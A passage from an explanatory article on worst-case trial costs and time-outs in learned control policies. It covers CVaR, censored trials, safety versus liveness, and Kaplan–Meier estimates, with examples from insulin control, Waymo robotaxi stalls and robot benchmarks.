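# Time-outs and Worst-Case Trial Costs in Learned Control Policies

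## Trials, costs, time limits and the tail of a distribution

A learned controller is a program that steers a machine by a rule that a computer worked out from data or trial and error, instead of one an engineer wrote by hand. Researchers train such controllers to walk, drive through clutter and handle objects, and mostly judge them by their mean time or score over many attempts. The mean can be good even when a few attempts never finish, or finish with a far worse time or score than usual, so the mean alone does not show whether there were any such attempts.

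Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the arithmetic. A controller that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 attempts and a cost of 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10. Against a budget of 25 it passes on average, though one attempt in ten costs four times the budget. They also measured gaps of this kind. On a simulated pushing task, one training method produced controllers with a mean cost of 20, inside the budget, while the worst tenth of attempts averaged 204. (Those controllers also made almost no progress at the task, so they were poor bargains in any case.)

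### Policies, trials and costs

A policy is the rule that maps what the controller observes, such as the distances to nearby walls, to what it does, such as setting the speeds of two wheels. Reinforcement learning is the usual method for training a policy by trial and error. An algorithm runs the policy, scores what happened and adjusts the policy to raise the score.

A trial is one run of the controller from a start condition to an end. Many papers call it an episode or a rollout. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard software library for simulated trials. In this library, a "reset" puts the simulated world into a starting state and each "step" carries out one action.

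The trial cost is the total, over a trial, of whatever the designer wants to penalise, and each step can add to it. If the cost is time, each step adds its duration. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) add one unit for each step a wheeled robot spends closer to an obstacle than a set danger distance, so the trial cost counts those steps. The choice of cost matters a good deal because a policy can have a bad tail in time but not in steps too close to an obstacle, or the reverse.

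A policy's score varies from trial to trial because start positions differ, sensors are noisy and wheels slip. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2024) illustrates this with an imaginary robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%. A second robot cooks a slightly plainer breakfast every day and has the same expected score. Most people would prefer the second robot. To compare real policies, Flageat and colleagues suggest adding a measure of spread, the median distance of a trial's score from the median score, because outliers hardly affect it. This makes it a sensible measure of everyday consistency but a poor measure of rare disasters, which are outliers.

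### How a trial ends

Some trials end because the task is done. Others end in a hard failure, a state from which the robot can no longer complete the task, for example because it has tipped over or hit something. Others would keep going, so the experimenter stops them at a set time limit. In a task with a goal, a trial that reaches the limit without meeting the goal is a time-out.

Towers and colleagues distinguish "termination", when a trial ends because of the state of the world, from "truncation", when it ends because of a time limit. Their library's predecessor did not clearly distinguish them. A truncated trial is censored. If a robot has not docked when the trial is cut off at two minutes, nobody knows whether it would have docked in the third minute or never, so the recorded duration is only a lower bound on the time it would have needed.

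Reaching the time limit is a bad result when the robot has to reach a destination, but the best possible result when the task is endurance, such as balancing a pole or staying upright. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) reports that in some simulated control tasks, learned controllers hit the limit more often as they improved. A log that records only "stopped by the clock" could therefore indicate success or failure, depending on the task. Even success at an endurance task holds only up to the limit. When Pardo and colleagues let a simulated one-legged hopper observe how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward at the very end to gain a little distance, and it would have fallen if the trial had continued.

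Success rates and collision rates do not always account for every trial. In navigation tests by He and colleagues, policies trained with the standard algorithm TD3 reached the goal in 76.7% of trials and collided in 15.0%. The other 8.3% did neither, presumably because the robot was still wandering when time ran out. Anyone who looked only at the collision rate would count those trials as safe.

### Two controllers for a docking robot

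Suppose a robot has to drive to its charger and dock. The numbers that follow are invented. Two controllers each make 200 attempts, the cost of each attempt is the time it takes in seconds, and the time limit is 120 seconds.

Controller A follows fixed rules that an engineer wrote. It docks in every trial, taking 20 seconds on average. Its ten slowest trials average 28 seconds, and the slowest takes 30. Controller B uses a learned policy. In 190 of its 200 trials, it docks in 12 seconds on average. In another six, it docks in 70 seconds on average. The remaining four are time-outs, each counted as 120 seconds.

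| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that end in docking | 200 | 196 |
| Time-outs | 0 | 4 |
| Mean cost | 20 s | 15.9 s |
| Mean of the ten worst trials | 28 s | 90 s |
| Maximum | 30 s | 120 s (the limit) |

B's total is 190 × 12 + 6 × 70 + 4 × 120 = 3,180 seconds, and dividing by 200 gives the mean of 15.9. On the mean, B wins by about four seconds. Its ten worst trials add up to 900 seconds, an average of 90, and there A wins by more than a minute. (A different time limit, or a different charge for a time-out, can change the ranking.)

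### Quantile, CVaR and maximum

The tail of a distribution of trial costs is its high-cost end, which can be measured in several ways. The quantile at level *p* is the smallest cost that at least a share *p* of the trials do not exceed; at 0.5 it is the median. In finance it is called value at risk, or VaR. When B's trials are sorted from lowest to highest cost, its quantile at 0.95 is the cost of the 190th trial, the slowest of the ordinary ones. A quantile marks where the tail begins but does not measure how far it extends, so B's would be the same whether the ten trials beyond it had taken 90 seconds on average or an hour each.

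Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, fills that gap. CVaR at α is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of trials. Tetteh and Fleming write it as

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where *C* is the trial cost and *F*⁻¹(*u*) is its quantile at level *u*. With a finite set of trials this usually comes down to averaging the worst few. Ten trials out of 200 are 5%, so CVaR at 0.05 is 28 seconds for A and 90 for B. At α = 1 the CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks it climbs toward the maximum.

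An equivalent formula comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, a paper on investment portfolios:

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \min_{u}\left\{u + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-u,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

Here *u* is a trial threshold, and the second term penalises the average amount by which costs exceed it. If α = 0.05 and *u* lies anywhere between the costs of B's 190th and 191st trials, ten trials exceed *u*, by 900 − 10*u* seconds in total. Dividing by 200 gives the average excess, dividing again by 0.05 gives 90 − *u*, and adding *u* back gives 90. This form is useful because an optimiser can search over *u* and the decision at the same time, without finding the quantile first.

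The maximum is the simplest measure and the most fragile, because it depends on a single trial and can only rise as trials are added. For B it is 120 seconds, which is the time limit, so any controller with at least one time-out would have the same maximum.

Here α always means the worst fraction of trials, as it does for Tetteh and Fleming and in *RCSP* (2026), a paper on a robot planner for crowds of moving obstacles, which explicitly defines α as the tail fraction. Many papers use the opposite convention, in which the number is a confidence level and the tail is what lies above it. Rockafellar and Uryasev, for example, use levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, meaning the worst 10%, 5% and 1%. Their convention is also used by He and colleagues and in *DR2-MPPI*, a 2026 robotics paper by Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues. The term "confidence level" does not reliably identify this convention,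 because *Return Capping* (2025) calls α a "confidence level" but uses it for the worst fraction. That paper is about rewards, so its worst trials are the ones at the bottom of the distribution.

Mixing up the two conventions can reverse a comparison. Suppose someone asks for the CVaR of the docking controllers "at 0.95", meaning the worst 5%, and a colleague averages the worst 95% instead. The colleague gets between 16 and 17 seconds for B and between 20 and 21 for A, so B looks safer. The correct figures are 90 seconds for B and 28 for A. A value close to 0 or 1 usually makes the convention clear, and at 0.5 the two agree. A value like 0.25 could mean the worst quarter or the worst three quarters, so the reader has to check the formula.

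### Heavy tails

Some distributions have a tail that thins out so slowly that a few trials make up much of the total cost. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential. The standard example is a power law, where for large *x*

$$P(C > x) \approx k\,x^{-a}.$$

In a power-law tail, the chance that a trial costs more than a large value *x* is about *kx*⁻ᵃ, where *k* is a constant and the exponent *a* is the tail index. Doubling *x* divides this chance by 2ᵃ, so a small index means a heavy tail. The variance is infinite when *a* is 2 or less. When *a* is 1 or less, the mean and the CVaR at every level are infinite too.

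The difference between tails is easy to underrate because two distributions can look alike in the middle. Suppose an exponential and a power-law distribution both start at 10 seconds and have a mean of 20 seconds, which requires a tail index of 2 for the power law. The chance of a cost above 120 seconds is about one in 60,000 for the exponential and one in 144 for the power law. The tail index also determines how far CVaR exceeds the quantile. Where the tail is an exact power law with index *a*, CVaR is *a*/(*a* − 1) times the quantile at which the tail starts, which is 1.5 times for an index of 3, twice for an index of 2, and 11 times for an index of 1.1.

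The time limit caps the cost of a docking trial at 120 seconds, so the recorded costs have a finite mean and variance whatever the controller does. If there is a heavy tail, it is in the durations the trials would have had without the limit, and the limit hides it. B's ten worst trials take up 28% of its total time, compared with 7% for A's. A heavy tail produces this sort of concentration, but ten trials, four of them censored, are far too few to estimate a tail index reliably, and even the CVaR of 90 needs a confidence interval.

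### Safety, liveness and deadlines

Computer scientists have older terms for the difference between going wrong and never finishing. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. The two kinds call for different methods of proof. It is a safety property that a program never stops with a wrong answer, and a liveness property that it stops at all. A program that loops forever has the first property but not the second. Similarly, a robot that never moves satisfies the safety property of not driving into anything.

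Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction exact in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of permitted runs. Every run that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair the damage. With a liveness property, any finite stretch of a run can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property. They also proved that every property is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property. In "Touch nobody before docking, and dock in the end", the first clause is the safety property and the second is the liveness property.

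"The robot eventually docks" is a liveness property, so no finite test can refute it. Even after B has circled the charger for two hours, it might still dock. Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property. "The robot docks within 120 seconds" fails if the robot has not docked by then, and nothing that happens later can change that. Each of B's four time-outs violates the property with the deadline, but none can disprove that B eventually docks.

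Henzinger (1992) accounts for this shift in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time. Without this condition, a run in which the clock never reached 120 would never miss the deadline. This problem does not arise in a simulator with fixed-length steps, because every step advances the time.

A budget works like a deadline when costs cannot be negative. The running total never falls, so a trial that exceeds a budget of 25 does so at a particular step and remains over budget. A limit on the mean or on CVaR is different because it applies to the whole collection of trials, so no single trial can violate it. For example, B could meet a limit of 100 seconds on its CVaR at 0.05 and still miss the docking deadline in one trial out of fifty.

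"Safety" in Alpern and Schneider's sense is a logical term, and violating a safety property need not cause harm. A robot vacuum cleaner that takes 121 seconds to dock when the limit is 120 violates such a property, but the delay harms no one.

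## When a stalled or very costly trial is a safety failure

A stalled insulin pump can kill its wearer, whereas a stalled vacuum cleaner only finishes late. Most harmless stalls can be distinguished from dangerous ones by asking whether the machine and everyone near it are safe if the controller does nothing more. If they are, the stall wastes time and perhaps some energy. If not, it is a safety failure, even if the machine never touched anything.

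When commands stop, the machine does whatever its hardware does without them. Many industrial arms lock their brakes, but a car at 50 km/h keeps rolling, and stopping it requires a further action that must succeed. Safety also depends on how long the machine goes without commands. If it is safe for ten seconds but not for ten minutes, stating how long it stays safe is more useful than calling it safe or unsafe.

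If a robot arm sorting bolts behind a fence gets stuck on one bolt forever, it hovers and harms nobody, so its designer can make it stop whenever its policy is even slightly uncertain. Stalling is no longer harmless if the arm is pressing on someone's hand, so the test applies to a situation rather than a type of machine.

A car stopped in a traffic lane is a mixed case. Its passengers are fairly safe on a quiet street but much less so on a freeway. "Near" also has to be read broadly here, because the person most at risk may be a patient two miles away, waiting for an ambulance stuck behind the car.

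Stopping an insulin pump does not reliably keep the wearer safe. If the pump has just given too much insulin, stopping it does not remove that dose, and the wearer's blood glucose keeps falling. A person with type 1 diabetes also becomes dangerously ill from lack of insulin if the pump stays stopped for many hours.

An aircraft in flight cannot safely stop and wait if its controller stalls. A small multirotor drone tumbles within seconds without constant correction. An airliner in steady flight may hold its course for hours, but it will eventually run out of fuel. A bench arm can follow the rule of stopping when in doubt, but an aircraft needs a rule more like handing control to whatever can still land it.

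The table for the invented docking robot does not contain enough information to apply the test. The log would show 120 seconds for each of Controller B's four time-outs whether the robot was circling in an empty storeroom, which is harmless, or had run out of battery in front of a fire door, which may not be.

Whether a completed trial with a very high cost is a safety failure depends on what the cost measures. Extra seconds of docking usually only cause delay. Minutes that a patient spends with too little glucose in the blood are themselves harmful, so a policy that produces very many of them in some trials has failed on safety even if no trial stalls.

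### An insulin controller with a good average

*Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests a partly learned insulin controller on simulated patients. Every five minutes the controller reads glucose from a sensor and sets a dose, aiming to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Insulin acts most strongly about an hour after the dose, so the controller has to plan ahead.

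The learned part is five neural networks that predict glucose from up to 24 hours of past readings and doses. Zhang and colleagues trained them on 83,600 recorded steps, a little over half from the simulator and the rest from intensive-care patients' records. They wrote everything else by hand. A search procedure runs possible dose sequences for the next hour through the learned model, each under 12 random disturbances, and scores the results with a fixed cost formula. The controller keeps only the first dose of the best sequence and searches again five minutes later. Before the pump delivers the dose, a "safety layer" clips it to at most 3 units and to within 0.75 units of the previous one.

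In the run that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the safety layer changed every proposed dose, by 1.665 units on average. That is more than half of the largest dose it allows. So the doses that the simulated patients received owed a great deal to two hand-written limits, and it is hard to tell how well the learned model would have done with looser ones. (When the researchers fitted the limits to each patient's sensitivity to insulin, the layer still changed 72% of doses.)

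The main experiment used ten virtual patients, with three random seeds each, under normal conditions and four kinds of disturbance. Under normal conditions, the patients spent an average of 3.8% of the time below 70, just inside the clinical threshold of 4%. The worst fifth of patients averaged 11.0%, or about 2.6 hours a day. The 11.0% figure is a CVaR at 0.2, taken over patients instead of trials.

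The gap between the average and the worst fifth of patients widened when sensor readings were degraded. When 5% of readings went missing at random, the average time below range rose to 9.2% and the worst fifth's rose to 37.4%, or nearly nine hours a day. That fifth accounted for about four fifths of all time below range. The effect of noisy readings would have been easier to miss, because the average time in the target range stayed at 77.6% while the worst fifth's time below range rose from 11.0% to 30.5%.

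Zhang and colleagues also compared four quantities that the search procedure could minimise. The variance penalty in the table steers the search away from doses for which the five networks' outputs differ. The tail objective averages the cost of only the costliest 20% of the disturbed simulations.

| What the planner minimises | Average time below range | Worst fifth of patients | Worst fifth, with 5% of readings missing |
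|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 6.1% | 18.4% | 45.1% |
| Mean cost and variance | 4.8% | 14.6% | 40.7% |
| Tail cost | 4.3% | 12.2% | 39.1% |
| Tail cost and variance | 3.8% | 11.0% | 37.4% |

The ranking was the same in all five conditions. Average outcomes improved along with the worst ones, so in this experiment caution about bad outcomes did not leave the typical patient worse off. The extra computing time, about 35 milliseconds per dose, hardly matters in a five-minute cycle.

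Zhang and colleagues report no uncertainty intervals or significance tests for this comparison, though. The worst fifth of ten patients is only two patients, so one unusual patient could change the figure a lot. In a separate comparison with other controllers, they give the worst fifth's time below range as 7.3% instead of 11.0%, for what appears to be the same controller in the same conditions. The ranking of the four objectives is plausible, but the sizes of the differences are uncertain. The gap between the average and the worst patients is much larger, and it recurs in every condition, much as it does in the robot benchmarks discussed under "Training a policy to reduce its worst costs".

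### Stopping in traffic

There is a good case that stopping is the safe state for road vehicles. A stationary car does not run anyone over, and if it stopped unnecessarily it can drive on a minute later, whereas nobody can undo a collision. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, noted in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* that developers often program autonomous systems to stop and request remote support when they are uncertain.

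A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 strained this design. Waymo (2026), which runs a large fleet of driverless taxis in the city, described the event in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a confirmation request and wait for the answer. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections until a worker got to them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

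Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two per car. The commission defines such a stop as one where the car could not proceed without outside help, so it is a kind of time-out with a 120-second limit. Waymo objects that the count includes ordinary traffic delays, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help.

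More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and Waymo's staff or others retrieved the remaining cars by hand. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. These figures support the view that stopping is safe, since nearly all the stalls were delays rather than hard failures. However, they don't measure how the stalls affected other people, which is the other view's concern.

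Fortune (2025) reported that some of the cars stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) covers a city hearing held in March 2026. A supervisor there showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind Waymo cars, and a deputy fire chief described how a firefighter had to leave other work to deal with a car encroaching on an emergency scene. In its own filing, Waymo mentions two cases in which first responders moved a car themselves.

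Much of the trouble came from how many cars stopped at once. The dark traffic lights led many cars to send the same request to one pool of remote workers. "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," Koopman said. One car waiting at a dark traffic light may well pass the do-nothing test when a hundred would fail it, so an operator needs to apply the test to the fleet as well as to the single car.

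Something similar happened on 4 July 2026, after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco reported in *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) that heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, left dozens of Waymo cars stranded. Some ran out of power and needed towing. There were no reports of injuries. Popa (2026) wrote in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that one resident sat in the jam for two hours.

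### Driving faults and operating faults

A stall can start in the driving policy or in the way the company runs the fleet. On 4 July at least part of the trouble was electrical. According to NBC Palm Springs (2026), Waymo said that extreme congestion disrupted operations and that some cars drained their batteries while idling. Better driving can't move a car with a flat battery, but more charge or fewer cars in the Presidio that night might have helped. Gazetteer SF also described videos of cars stuck in a roundabout, which could have been due to a driving fault or the congestion.

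The blackout is harder to classify. The driving software handled most dark traffic lights, and the immediate cause of the long waits was a backlog in remote help. But the rule that a car should wait indefinitely for an answer is part of how the car drives. Waymo's remedies address both the cars' behavior and the remote help. The company can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests, and an alert goes off when requests about dark traffic lights surge.

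Remote help can also fail because of its procedures. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026) describes a car that blocked emergency crews for over three minutes at a fatal gas explosion while a remote dispatcher asked an officer for identification. A program wrote this summary, so it is weaker evidence than a filing or testimony. Markey (2026), a US senator who investigated remote assistance, found that standards and qualifications for remote assistance workers vary widely between companies.

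Other incidents strongly suggest a fault in the driving itself. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, wrote to all developers of driverless cars on 8 July about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. It had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA named no company, but it rejected the defence that these are rare edge cases and classed the inability to handle them as a "functional insufficiency".

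The ambulance crew is equally stuck in either case, but the remedy depends on which part failed. A developer can retrain a policy that does not recognise a flare, but retraining will not shorten a queue of requests to remote workers or charge a battery. Testing must also cover more than the policy, because a simulator that contains only the car and the road cannot reproduce an overload of remote workers.

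Making the cars stop less readily would not solve the problem either, because driving on is sometimes the dangerous choice. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 because they had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

### What crash statistics leave out

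The industry's main safety claim rests on crash rates, which can miss the harm caused by stalled cars. Waymo publishes data comparing its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, and says its cars are significantly less likely to cause crashes with serious injuries. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a 2026 CNN investigation of government records, police reports, lawsuits and videos, which found hundreds of incidents of other kinds, including obstruction of emergency services. City leaders in Austin, for example, said that Waymo cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

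The reply is fair but limited. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026 alone, so even several hundred incidents would be a very low rate per ride. Human drivers block ambulances too, and we cannot tell from a list of robotaxi incidents which group does it more often. NHTSA's letter does not settle this, since it gives no count and does not link any injury to a delay.

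But a crash rate cannot settle it either. It divides crashes by distance driven, and a car that stands in front of an ambulance for three minutes adds nothing to either number. If the patient dies because of the delay, the crash rate stays the same. The low crash rate and the blocked ambulances can both be real, and someone who wants to know about the second needs a count of stalls, with their durations and places. (Duties to report such stalls come up under "Reporting the tail and deciding whether to deploy".)

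### The freezing robot problem

A robot moving through a crowd of pedestrians can also stall. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes unnecessary manoeuvres to avoid collisions.

Trautman and Krause argued that freezing has little to do with the forecasts for individual people or the uncertainty in them. Uncertain forecasts do make a planner keep clear of a large area around each pedestrian, and in a crowd those areas soon cover the whole floor. But in a dense crowd there may be no gap even with perfect forecasts of where each person would walk if the robot were not there. People get through because others make room for them, and a planner that forecasts each person separately from the robot leaves this out. *Robot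 navigation in dense human crowds*, a later paper from the same group, therefore proposes a model in which people and robot avoid each other jointly, so that the planner can rely on some cooperation. This removes one cause of freezing but creates a new risk if a particular pedestrian does not step aside.

Suppose a third hypothetical controller for the docking robot never moves. In 200 trials it has no collisions and 200 time-outs. No controller could beat it on a chart of collisions alone, and a team that tuned its controllers by that chart would gradually move towards one that stays still. A team that looks only at time-outs can just as easily make the opposite mistake, and may come to favour a policy that moves ahead despite the risk of collision.

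Collision and time-out rates only make sense together, from the same trials. If a new policy halves the collisions and the time-outs stay level, it has probably learned to avoid obstacles better. If the time-outs rise by as much as the collisions fall, it may only have learned to wait, and whether that is an improvement depends on where the robot waits. In He and colleagues' navigation tests, some trials ended with neither a collision nor an arrival. These would be a nuisance in an empty warehouse, but in a hospital corridor some of them could leave a robot blocking a bed.

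## Setting the time limit and scoring trials that reach it

The number of time-outs depends on where the experimenter sets the limit. Controller B, the learned policy in the invented docking example, had four time-outs in 200 trials with a limit of 120 seconds. With a limit of 60 seconds it would have had at least five, because its six slow dockings averaged 70 seconds and so at least one took longer than 60. With a limit of ten minutes it might have had none. The experimenter must also choose what duration to record for a trial that times out, and either decision can change which controller looks faster.

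### Choosing the limit

A time limit is best based on when delay starts to do harm. Suppose the docking robot begins each attempt with enough battery for 600 seconds. A limit of 600 seconds then separates the attempts in which it docks in time from those in which its battery runs out first. But this limit hides differences between docking times under 600 seconds, so a controller that took 590 seconds on every attempt would have a perfect record. Delay also becomes harmful sooner in some places than in others, so one limit may not suit them all.

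If nobody knows when harm begins, a team can set the limit as a multiple of the time a person or an older controller takes. B's limit of 120 seconds is four times the slowest trial of Controller A, the hand-written one. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) allowed a robot arm 30 seconds to move each item between two bins. That is about 11 times the 2.7 seconds a person needs by hand, but only about three times the roughly 10.5 seconds a person needs when steering the arm remotely. A limit set this way shows whether the robot is much slower than the reference, but not whether the delay matters to anyone waiting for it.

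Evaluators with limited testing time have a reason to set shorter limits. At 120 seconds each, 200 trials take at most 6 hours 40 minutes, while at 600 seconds they could take over 33 hours. The actual difference is usually far smaller because only the unfinished trials use the extra time. For B, the longer limit would add at most 4 × 480 seconds, or 32 minutes, and would show whether the four stalled robots dock within 600 seconds. A shorter limit saves substantial time when most trials time out, but it then leaves the eventual outcome of most trials unknown.

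Algorithm configuration, the search for settings that make a program run fast, has the same problem because a few runs can take extremely long. *A Survey of Methods for Automated Algorithm Configuration* (2022) describes a standard under which the limit need only reach a chosen quantile of the run times, so the score ignores how much longer the remaining runs would have taken. That suits someone who wants most jobs done quickly, but it discards information about the worst trials that a safety assessment needs. With a limit at B's 0.95 quantile, each of B's ten worst trials would count as about as long as its slowest ordinary one.

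### What to charge for a time-out

The simplest treatments of B's four time-outs give very different means. A's mean is 20 seconds in every case, since it had no time-outs.

| Treatment of the four time-outs | B's mean | Faster on average |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 13.8 s | B |
| Charge the limit, 120 s | 15.9 s | B |
| Charge twice the limit, 240 s | 18.3 s | B |
| Charge ten times the limit, 1,200 s | 37.5 s | A |

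Dropping time-outs is the worst of these, because a controller can improve its score by failing on the hard trials. Sahak, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, simulated a robot that meets temporary obstacles on a network of routes. One method they compared rules out every blocked route for the rest of the trial, so it can run out of routes. It reached the goal within an hour in only 13.1% of trials. Sahak and colleagues counted each failure as a full hour, which gave a mean of 3,136 seconds. These figures imply that its successful trials took about a minute each. A simple rule, which waits for people and drives around everything else, always reached the goal and averaged 210 seconds. Dropping the failures would have made the first method look at least three times as fast as this rule.

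Scoring a timed-out trial at the limit avoids this, but it treats a robot that never docked almost like one that docked at 119 seconds. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (2022) raises the same objection about software run times. The resulting mean is still useful as a lower bound. For example, *Procrastinating with Confidence* (2019) records runs that hit a 300-second limit as having finished at 300 seconds. This understates the differences between a program's settings, but 95% of settings still took at least 100 times as long as the best one.

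Scoring each time-out as a multiple of the time limit increases the penalty for not finishing. *ParamILS* (2014) defines the penalised average runtime, in which an unfinished run counts as *p* times the limit. The 2021 SAT Competition, a contest for programs that solve logic problems, used a factor of 2, and *Run2Survive* (2020) uses 10. Of the docking controllers, B beats A with a factor of 2 but loses with a factor of 10, because A does better once each time-out counts as more than 325 seconds, or about 2.7 times the limit.

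A penalised mean can also fall when the limit rises. Suppose three of B's four timed-out trials would have docked at 150 seconds and the fourth would never have docked. If the penalty is ten times the limit, raising the limit from 120 to 160 seconds would cut B's mean from 37.5 to 23.8 seconds, although the robot drove the same way. A penalty based on a real consequence does not have this problem. If a technician needs 20 minutes to fetch a stranded robot, 1,200 seconds is a sensible penalty at any limit.

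The median can be calculated without choosing a score for timed-out trials, but B's median would hardly change if it had 90 time-outs instead of four. *ParamILS* reports that minimising the median produced program settings that timed out on a large share of the test problems, though always under half.

Another approach is to assign a value to each duration. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* starts from six conditions that a reasonable person's preferences might meet. *Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2023) highlights the two that are specific to run times, which are that a faster run is at least as good as a slower one and that a finished run is strictly better than a time-out. A utility function that falls from 1 to 0 as time passes can describe any preferences that meet all six conditions. The docking team would then have to say how much worse a docking at 500 seconds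 is than one at 12. This is harder than picking a factor of 10, but it makes the judgement explicit, so others can dispute it.

### If the four trials would never finish

Treating the time-outs as censored means recording only that each of the four trials would have taken more than 120 seconds. The consequences depend on how long they would have run. If they would never finish, and each costs the limit *L*, then B's mean for any limit from 120 seconds up is

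$$\frac{2700 + 4L}{200} = 13.5 + 0.02L .$$

B's mean passes A's 20 seconds when the limit exceeds 325 seconds, and it reaches 25.5 seconds at a limit of 600. The mean of B's worst 5% of trials is 42 + 0.4*L*, which grows much faster, from 90 seconds at the original limit to 282 at 600. With no limit, both means are infinite.

If the four robots had instead docked just after 120 seconds, B's mean with a 600-second limit would be about 15.9 seconds. The original test therefore shows only that this mean lies between 15.9 and 25.5 seconds. A's mean is in that range, so the 200 trials with a 120-second limit cannot show which controller is faster on average with a 600-second limit. Running the four stalled trials for longer could settle this.

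### The Kaplan–Meier curve and the restricted mean

Trials often stop at different times, because a battery runs low or somebody needs the corridor. Kaplan and Meier published a method for such data in 1958, and it is now a standard tool of survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes until an event happens. The event can be a death, a repair or a docking. The method estimates *S*(*t*), the probability that a trial is still unfinished at time *t*:

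$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

The *tᵢ* are the times at which at least one trial finished, *dᵢ* is the number that finished at that time, and *nᵢ* is the number still running just before it. The curve starts at 1 and drops at each *tᵢ* by the share of running trials that finished. A trial that stops early causes no drop, but it is not counted in later *nᵢ*.

A separate hypothetical test has five docking trials. Three end in docking, at 10, 20 and 40 seconds. An operator stops another at 30 seconds to clear the corridor, and the last reaches the 120-second limit.

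| Time | What happens | Running just before | Curve afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | One docks | 5 | 1 × 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 20 s | One docks | 4 | 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 |
| 30 s | Operator stops one | 3 | 0.6 |
| 40 s | One docks | 2 | 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 |
| 120 s | Limit stops one | 1 | 0.3 |

The restricted mean survival time is the average time a trial runs up to a chosen cap τ, and it equals the area under the curve up to that point:

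$$\text{RMST}(\tau) = \int_0^{\tau} S(t)\,dt .$$

With τ = 120, the area is the sum of four rectangles, 10 × 1 + 10 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.3 = 54 seconds. Recording the interrupted trial as 30 seconds would give a mean of 44 seconds, and dropping it would give 47.5. The Kaplan–Meier method in effect gives that trial the average of the two trials that lasted longer, (40 + 120)/2 = 80 seconds.

For Controller B, the method changes nothing below the limit, because every unfinished trial stopped at the same 120 seconds. The curve ends at 4/200, or 2%, and the restricted mean is 15.9 seconds, the same as when time-outs are scored as 120 seconds. The label is more accurate, though, because it describes the mean time spent within the first 120 seconds without implying that the unfinished trials finished at the limit.

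The method assumes that the reason for stopping a trial is unrelated to how long the trial would have taken. This holds when an operator stops a trial because they need the corridor, but not when they stop robots that look lost. In that case, slow trials are removed from the count and the curve is too optimistic.

A random limit satisfies the assumption by design. Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (2022), in *Too much information*, studied a program that solves logic problems. It took at most 95 minutes on the original problems but more than ten days on some modified versions. They could not wait for every run to finish, so they gave each one 5,000 seconds plus a random extra time that averaged 12 hours. The limits did not depend on the difficulty of the runs, and the longer ones revealed part of the tail of run times that a uniform short limit would have hidden. A robotics team could do the same by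 giving a random tenth of its trials a much longer limit.

### The PhAIL benchmark

PhAIL, from the company Positronic Robotics, applies these methods to real robots. A robot arm moves items from one bin to another. Arkhangelskiy tested four publicly available policies that turn camera images into arm movements: OpenPI, GR00T, ACT and SmolVLA. All four were trained on the same 449 human demonstrations, about 13 hours of work with wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. A scheduler picked the policy for each episode at random, and the operator did not know which one was running. The analysis covers about 600 episodes with the policies and 396 with a human steering the arm.

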